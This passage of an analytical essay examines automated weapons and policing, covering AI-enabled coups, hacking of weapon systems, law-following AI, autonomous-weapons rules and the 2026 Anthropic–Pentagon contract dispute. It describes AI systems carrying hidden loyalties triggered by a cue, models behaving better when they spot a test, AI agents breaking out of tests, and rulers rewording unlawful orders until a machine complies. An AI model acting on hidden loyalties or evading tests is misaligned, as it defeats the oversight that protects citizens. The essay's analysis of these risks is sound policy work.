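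The wider research is disputed. Chenoweth and Stephan expanded the article into a book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), and issued corrected tables for it in April 2026. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, say that the book misreported some results and that its main finding, that nonviolence works better than violence, does not hold under reasonable changes to the analysis. Chenoweth and Stephan have since released a working paper whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong", according to Chenoweth's *Data Projects*. The dispute is mostly about nonviolence, and a government could still depend on its soldiers' obedience whichever side is right. But it is a reason to distrust precise figures, such as the claim, repeated in cmarmitage's essay *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, that defections make success forty-six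 times more likely, which is roughly ten times the figure in the article.

Researchers have also become less sure about what makes forces defect. Gates and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nonviolent tactics were much more likely than violent ones to lead to defection, although Stephan and Chenoweth had found no significant effect. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2026), which two of the same researchers co-wrote, called the evidence "limited and mixed".

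No government has had a robot army, so the nearest historical comparison may be security forces that were unusually loyal to a dictator personally. The replication record for *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* sets out the argument that people are less likely to start a large nonviolent uprising against such a dictator, and that his forces are more likely to repress one if it starts. If so, the main effect of obedient machines might be unseen, because people who expected the machines to obey would not start an uprising.

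This kind of loyalty is hard to build in people. *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found that forces were more likely to defect from rulers who had used a broad set of measures to protect themselves against their own military. These typically include setting up rival units and promoting relatives, which can make other officers resentful but wouldn't have that effect on a machine.

### When people obey

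People also obey terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men to murder the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse any older men who did not feel up to it. Christopher Browning writes in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward to be excused. More dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

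A refusal can also fail because the ruler finds somebody else to carry out the order. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. Other officers led them into the city, the army killed at least several hundred people, and a court-martial sent Xu to prison. In October 1993, the army hesitated when Yeltsin ordered it to attack the Moscow parliament building, but then shelled it.

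An order is more likely to be stopped if it has to pass through more people. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that it passes through ten officers, any of whom can stop it. If each has a 2% chance of refusing, about the share who first stepped forward at Józefów, the order gets through 82% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, it gets through 35% of the time. This assumes that the officers decide independently and that nobody replaces those who refuse, so it probably overstates the protection. Still, ten officers can stop an order that any one of them would probably have passed on. Ten copies of one AI model would add much less protection, because they can all be misled together.

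Human forces have also seized power themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Machines that reliably refused to join a coup would have been better than the soldiers who carried them out, so the political argument is against machines that obey whoever commands them.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

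In a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson and colleagues describe three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier. They assume AI far more capable than today's, able to outperform leading human experts. Most of their military scenarios also assume that AI can control robots that replace soldiers.

A leader could openly have military machines built to be loyal to him. A head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces, so he can reasonably ask that the machines obey him. In one scenario, a government under threat from a rival hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. This is dangerous even if nobody plans a coup, because the conflict appears only when a president gives an illegal order, after the robots are already in service.

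The loyalty could also be hidden. A company's chief executive might secretly have its AI systems trained to serve him, and those systems could then pass the loyalty on to others they help design, including military ones. Researchers have already trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appears. Davidson and colleagues concede that present examples of such deception are basic and easy to discover. They worry that if AI did most of the work of building AI, few people would be in a position to notice a hidden loyalty.

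Finally, a few people could have access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. They could use it to plan a coup, break into other people's military systems or design weapons in secret, so they might not need the armed forces to have adopted robots.

A coup does not require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues cite coups that succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana, because the rest of the army did not intervene. A president with a battalion of robots that obey him would still lose to an army prepared to fight them, unless he could disable its weapons or persuade it that he had already won.

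The report gives no measured probability for any of these scenarios. Open loyalty is the most plausible, because it needs no technical breakthrough in deception and leaders have always wanted it. A city could create a small version by buying patrol robots that take orders only from the mayor's office.

Some of the countermeasures they propose would also work against ordinary abuse. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures would cost money and make the systems harder to connect, which would affect a programme like Golden Dome more than most because it is designed to link everything together.

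### Intruders, insiders and suppliers

People with no right to command a weapon can also take control of it by hacking. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed tests of American weapons from 2012 to 2017. Testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon under development that they examined, and in one case took full control within a day. Officials in charge of some programmes dismissed the results as unrealistic.

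Two reports found gaps in the cyber security of American missile defence. In December 2018 the Defense Department's inspector general published an audit of five of the 104 sites that held technical information about ballistic missile defences. The five sites did not consistently apply basic protections, and one had not fixed a software flaw known since 1990. The audit covered design information, not control of the interceptors, but that information would be useful to an attacker. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Missile Defense Agency had missed its annual goals for operational cyber security assessments since 2017. The agency had cancelled the assessments planned for 2020 while it changed its approach to testing.

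The Pentagon may have fixed much of this since, and it keeps detailed results secret. But the tests predate the AI agents that broke into companies' computers in 2026. More automation also makes a break-in more dangerous, because an intruder who reaches a fully automatic battery may be able to fire it or turn it off without having to fool a crew with a corrupted display.

Insiders already have access that an intruder would have to steal. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, refused to give his managers the passwords to a network that carried much of the city's data, including police records. The city could not administer the network for 12 days, until Childs gave the passwords to the mayor. He wasn't trying to seize power, but if the network had controlled armed robots, the city could not have given them new orders.

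A supplier may have the same access in many places at once. In March 2021 hackers got into Verkada, which runs security cameras over the internet, and could watch through about 150,000 of them, including some in jails and police stations. Suppliers can also use their position openly. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. His refusal was legal and some people agreed with it, but a businessman rather than a government made the decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, so more military decisions may come to depend on a few suppliers.

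### A machine that refuses unlawful orders

If the danger is blind obedience, engineers could try to build machines that disobey when they should. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve the people they work for only within the law. The agents would have legal duties of their own and would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A government staffed by agents without this restraint ("AI henchmen", in the paper's term) could be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people.

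O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, whereas earlier proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. They also argue that suing officials afterwards is a weak safeguard in government because immunity often protects the state, as the families of the Iran Air passengers found. The group's later report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously calls the technology "plausibly desirable".

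This idea would clearly have worked in only one of the three historical refusals. South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by a majority vote, so a machine given its text could have inferred that soldiers must not stop lawmakers from voting. In Moscow the plotters claimed that Gorbachev was ill and that his vice-president had lawfully taken over. A machine that accepted this claim might have obeyed them, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to be easier than people to deceive about recent events. The Leipzig march was illegal under East German law, so a machine that followed that law faithfully would have broken up the march.

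Somebody therefore has to decide which law the machine follows and who interprets it. If the government of the day interprets it, a ruler can change the law before giving the order. Courts may take months to rule, as South Korea's did, but the machine has to act within minutes. International human rights law would have protected the marchers in Leipzig, but few governments would buy police robots programmed to put a treaty above their own statutes. A human officer can feel that shooting into a crowd is wrong without settling any of these questions.

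Verification is a separate problem. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that before trusting agents with power, governments should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) likewise treats technical feasibility separately from the proposal's legal foundations. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same, but no instrument can measure whether a robot would refuse an illegal order. Tests help, but a model may behave better when it recognises signs of a test, and a ruler could replace the tested software overnight.

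A ruler could also keep rewording an unlawful order until a machine agrees to it. Suppose each wording has an independent 1% chance of working. After 100 attempts, the ruler would have a 63% chance of finding one that works, and could then send it to every copy of the machine. An officer who has refused an order twice is likely to remember it and tell somebody. A law-following machine should also record every order it refuses where a court or parliament can see it.

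Even with these faults, a machine that can refuse orders would be safer than one that simply obeys, and a police force that is going to automate anyway should prefer it. But its ability to refuse would not be a good reason to replace officers. Refusal by groups of reluctant people has never been very dependable, and nobody can yet show that the machine's refusals would be even that dependable.

### Crowds and missiles

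The ability to refuse orders matters most in policing, because governments use police against their own citizens. The orders that most need refusing, such as firing on a march or arresting the opposition, are police orders even when soldiers carry them out. Automating riot control and political arrests could remove most of the protection that refusal provides, while automating traffic fines removes little of it.

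The argument is much weaker for missile defence. Hardly any officer would refuse to stop a missile heading for a city, and nobody should want them to. Interceptors also cannot be used to occupy a parliament. People have been valuable in missile warning because they could judge whether an attack was real, as Petrov did in 1983, but a more accurate machine could in principle replace that judgement. Protection against intruders matters more here than conscience, because anyone who seized control of the system could switch it off just before an attack.

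Conscience matters again when the target might have people in it. On 11 September 2001 the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, passed on authority to shoot down hijacked airliners. The 9/11 Commission found that officers at the air defence centre responsible for New York and Washington did not relay it to their fighter pilots, partly because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. Their hesitation led to no deaths, because the last hijacked aircraft had already crashed, and relaying the order might have endangered the many other airliners still trying to land. A decent officer might also refuse an order, based on software's prediction of an attack, to destroy another country's missiles before launch. Missile defence programmes that include such strikes therefore need people who can refuse to carry them out, even if operating their interceptors does not require this.

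## The rules in force and the dispute over human command

Governments could pass laws that keep people in charge of these decisions. For weapons, they have mostly relied on policies they can rewrite on their own. Police face firmer limits, especially in Europe.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining "appropriate". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before any unit uses them.

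Some defensive weapons do not need that approval. The weapon must protect a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against an attack that is very sudden or large enough to overwhelm the defenders. It must fire only at equipment, and an operator must be able to stop it. Phalanx on a ship and a Patriot battery beside an airfield both seem to qualify.

Golden Dome probably would not qualify for the exemption, which is for "local defense". The shield would cover a continent, and its interceptors in orbit would have no crew to protect. If its software chose targets without an operator's approval, senior officials would have to approve the system first, though the deputy defense secretary can waive that requirement when forces urgently need a weapon.

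The Pentagon is supposed to be rewriting the directive. President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes as an order to speed up AI adoption. The memorandum gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That deadline passed in early September, but as of December 2026 no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

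The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. The new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so both statements could be accurate.

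Policies like these also depend on people following them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's auditors of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use, although the department's 2021 guidelines encourage this. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

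Congress has passed one law that bears directly on orbital missile defence. In December 1987, when Ronald Reagan's administration was planning space weapons against Soviet missiles, Congress barred federal agencies from developing command systems for boost-phase defence that could open fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The law appears to be still in force, but it doesn't specify whether one decision could cover every shot in an attack, and no court is known to have interpreted it. The law would hardly limit anything if a general could satisfy it by switching the system on in the morning, but requiring approval of each shot would leave Golden Dome's orbital interceptors very little time to work.

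In the defence act for 2025, Congress adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It also doesn't cover the warning software that would inform such a decision, so a president could comply with it while relying on an AI's summary that nobody had time to check.

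### Two more years of talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the ordinary law of war applies to them. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, have discussed the subject for more than a decade. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, campaigners asked members for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

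Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. On 21 November the members agreed only to work until 2028 on a possible accord, which may or may not be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

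The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the ambassador of Brazil, one of seven countries that had proposed negotiations, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". That is true, but even a successful treaty might leave missile defence largely alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has pushed for binding rules since 2021, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. It would restrict the rest mainly to targeting objects that are military by nature, which include warheads, and would limit where and for how long the weapons operate. The convention governs armed conflict, so a new protocol would do little about police robots in peacetime.

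### What police may automate

A 2016 European Union directive on police data forbids basing decisions that seriously harm a person solely on automated processing, unless a national or EU law allows it and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Because the ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, a police force could easily evade it by adding an officer who approves everything. In 2023 the EU's highest court made a similar rule for private firms harder to evade by holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a police risk score, though the court has not said so.

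Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has barred software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public, except to find victims or people suspected of certain serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. Police normally need permission from a judge or independent authority first, and they may not rely on the system's output alone for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

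Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, overrule it and stop it. Two trained people must separately check a remote face match before anyone acts on it, but national law can exempt police from this requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European missile shield would not have to meet Article 14.

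Britain, by contrast, has loosened its limits on automated police decisions. Its law used to bar police from making significant decisions about people by computer alone unless another law authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes took effect in February 2026, allows many such decisions if police tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Police can withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. The older restriction still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, including face matches, so an arrest ordered by facial recognition alone would need explicit legal authority.

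The United States has no comparable national law, and rules vary by state. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, limits police face searches to listed serious crimes and requires independent evidence in addition to a match before an arrest. Such a rule could have prevented the arrest of Robert Williams. Maryland's law does not cover gun-detection software, so it did not protect Taki Allen, the Maryland student whom police handcuffed in 2025 after a false gun alert.

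### The hypothetical missile

A contract dispute in 2026 involved both missile defence and domestic surveillance. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company said in a later court filing that it had agreed to drop all its other restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

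Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that current AI is "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and lacks the judgement of trained troops. His concern about surveillance was that AI can combine location records, browsing histories and other harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*).

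In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a hypothetical question. If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them, would Anthropic refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons? *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the account of Amodei's reply "patently false" and said every version of the contract Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defence.

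No recording or transcript of the conversation is public, so outsiders cannot settle what Amodei said. But Michael's later account, on a podcast in March, partly supports Anthropic on the exception. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he recalled raising the missile example and being told "OK, we'll give you an exception for that". The exception may have come after the December exchange, in which case both accounts could be roughly right. Either way, the two sides had apparently agreed on missile defence before the dispute became public.

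Michael's main objection was to bargaining over exceptions. After Anthropic offered one for missile defence, he asked about a drone swarm, and Anthropic offered an exception for that too. He said he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, and he wanted a supplier that would not "wig out in the middle". This is a serious argument, because a commander who has planned around a tool needs to know before an attack whether its maker will allow its use.

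His case for automatic missile defence was weaker. He imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and said that people might not be able to tell by eye what they were shooting at. SecurityWeek reported that he considered the risk low because the shot would be fired in space at something already on its way to attack. That assumes the target has been identified correctly, but the main danger of an automatic shot in space is shooting down a satellite launcher mistaken for a missile. A missile from China would also take around half an hour to arrive, so the 90 seconds would cover only part of its flight.

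Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called Anthropic's limits reasonable, even though he had run Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google abandoned in 2018 after its staff protested. He said that language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). The evidence from simulated crises and from the AI agents that broke out of their tests also suggests this, although none of it comes from testing a model on intercepting missiles.

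The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides seemed to want the same thing but disagreed about who could enforce it. Definitions made agreement harder. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The meaning of "surveillance" was just as unclear. Michael complained that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon collect public information on people in bulk. Much of that collection is probably lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not have met Amodei's concern. A contract for "all lawful uses" would also have offered little protection on weapons, because few laws restrict autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can revise its own directive.

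### Sanctions and lawsuits

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Amodei refused on 26 February, noting that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly sided with Anthropic on the limits.

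Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion. Contractors also had to stop using it in work for the department. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to be given this label.

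The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under one of the laws, which applies only to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She thought officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising them (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

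The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation even if the company means well, because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to block a military task. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as such a risk.

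Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to be public. The ban therefore stands for Pentagon work, while other agencies may use Claude.

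Neither court had to decide whether software may fire an interceptor by itself. Trump's June memorandum settled part of the argument about suppliers, at least as policy. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, and *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026) reports that it bars them from altering those models without prior approval. These rules would help protect a missile crew from a supplier that tried to disable its model during an attack, but a supplier that found a dangerous fault would also have to wait for permission to fix it.

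### A person approves every shot or arrest

Requiring approval for each action gives a person the chance to catch a false alarm before anything irreversible happens. In missile defence this works when there are few missiles and they are coasting through space, because a commander has several minutes and can telephone a radar station. It doesn't work in a large attack. If 200 missiles took off within five minutes, one officer would have a second and a half to decide on each.

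The officer could instead approve a response to the whole attack. One order might allow shots at anything launched from a particular missile field in the next ten minutes, leaving the computer to match interceptors to missiles. A person would still judge whether the attack was real, and a mistake in that judgment could start a war. But nobody would check each object, so the system could shoot down a satellite launched from the same area during those ten minutes. Against a missile in its boost phase, the officer would have to give even that single order within about 30 seconds.

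Police rarely have that excuse, since they can usually still find a suspect later. Approval fails in policing mainly because, as the experiments on supervision found, reviewers often accept the machine's output. Maryland addresses this by requiring evidence that did not come from the machine. That seems better than the EU's requirement for a second reviewer, who may look at the same photograph and make the same mistake.

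### A person watches and can stop it

When human supervisors have a veto, the weapon fires unless somebody stops it. This is an advantage once an attack has begun, because the ship is still defended if an operator freezes or a cable is cut. But supervisors can be far too slow to intervene, as when the Gettysburg's strike group took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

Wright argued that a boost-phase interceptor should wait about 30 seconds before firing, to see where the missile is going. The system could announce its target at the start of that wait and fire at the end unless somebody objected. The supervisor would then have as long to decide as an officer who has to give approval. The two arrangements would differ only in what happens if the person does nothing, so the choice between them depends on whether it is worse to fire wrongly or to hold fire wrongly. The system should hold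 fire by default in peacetime, when an alarm is probably false, but it should probably fire by default after missiles have begun to land.

A police agency might want only a veto over automated decisions because it has too many cases to review, and not every speeding ticket needs deliberation. But silence can end up counting against people, as it did when Michigan's MiDAS system labelled claimants as fraudsters by default for not answering a questionnaire they had never seen. Suspending the penalty until the person has received proper notice and had time to object works for a fine, which the state can repay. It can't work for an arrest or a stun weapon, because the harm is done before anyone can object, so in those cases silence should never authorize the machine to act.

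### Orders written in advance

Advance control directives, orders that Devitt modelled on patients' instructions to doctors, offer a third arrangement. Their appeal for missile defence is that people would have months to decide, with lawyers present, instead of 30 seconds during an alarm.

The medical comparison is imperfect. A patient's directive covers her own body, while a commander's would affect airline passengers who never agreed to it. Doctors and relatives can also interpret a directive when something unexpected happens, but a machine would apply the words literally. The officers who set up the Soviet warning satellites would not have written an exception for sunlight reflecting off clouds, because they had not thought of it.

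A directive could limit the damage from such surprises by capping what the system may do and making its authority expire. One for Golden Dome might look like this, with invented figures:

| Setting | What the shield may do without further approval | Who may order it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Track objects, warn people and propose shots | Standing order | Never |
| Alert | Fire up to 20 interceptors at missiles from one named country, if two independent sensors report them | Defence secretary | After 12 hours |
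| Attack | Fire at any missile heading for the defended area | President or defence secretary, after a confirmed attack | After one hour |

The expiry times greatly reduce the risk of firing by mistake. If an automatic setting had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of firing at something harmless, leaving it on all year would give about a 31% chance of this happening at least once. If it were on only during alerts, and these totalled ten days a year, the chance would be about 1%. Caps also carry a risk, because an enemy who learned that the limit was 20 could send 20 decoys first.

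Police already work under something similar. A legislature sets a speed limit and a fine, and a camera applies them to every driver alike. People can read the rule beforehand and vote against those who made it, which they can't do when the decision is left to an officer's discretion. Force is different because it is lawful only when it is necessary against a particular person at a particular moment, and nobody can know that months earlier. The shotgun trap in the Iowa farmhouse was in effect an order written in advance, and the court's objection to it would also apply to a robot with a stun weapon. Directives for police machines are much safer as prohibitions. A city could ban robots from ever using force on their own, and a robot could obey without understanding anybody's intentions.

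### Who may turn up the automation

One missile shield could use all three arrangements at different times, so somebody has to decide when to switch between them. General Guetlein has said that Golden Dome could become more automatic as a threat grows, but he has not said who would decide that it had grown enough.

In a surprise attack there may be no time for anyone to decide. The Hwasong-18 leaves 100 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight, and an aide could easily take that long to find the defence secretary. The defence would therefore still be in the previous day's setting when the first missiles were launched. This makes the normal setting the most important choice in the design. If it requires approval, the boost-phase interceptors may be too late to stop the first missiles, and the older midcourse interceptors will have to stop them. If it doesn't, weapons in orbit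 will be able to fire without approval every day, including days when several countries launch satellites.

For intercontinental missiles, the first risk looks easier to accept because the midcourse phase allows 20 minutes or more. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave far less time, which strengthens the case for a more automatic setting. Supporters of that setting would still have to explain why the existing batteries around Washington, which can be switched to automatic for a small area, would not be enough.

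Giving missile defence software more authority should be harder than reducing its authority. A defence secretary could reasonably make the decision to increase it, because he or she answers to the president and can be called before Congress. Any watch officer who sees something wrong should be able to reduce it. Some of the evidence for an increase should also come from outside the software, since a fault could otherwise cause a false report of an attack and lead people to let the same software respond.

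The supplier is a poor choice to hold that switch, and the Pentagon's case against Anthropic is strong on this point, because voters can't remove a company's chief executive and he may not know what is happening in a battle. But taking the decision away from suppliers leaves it with officials who can change their own directive. Albergotti cites an argument in the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should set such rules, rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive. Congress could start by specifying what the 1987 law means by a human decision and at what level someone must make it.

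A city faces the same question on a smaller scale and has more time to answer it. San Francisco's supervisors voted on armed robots in public, then reversed their decision within eight days after protests. A police department that could switch its machines to a more automatic setting with an update would avoid that public debate, so the council should have to vote on the setting as well as the purchase.
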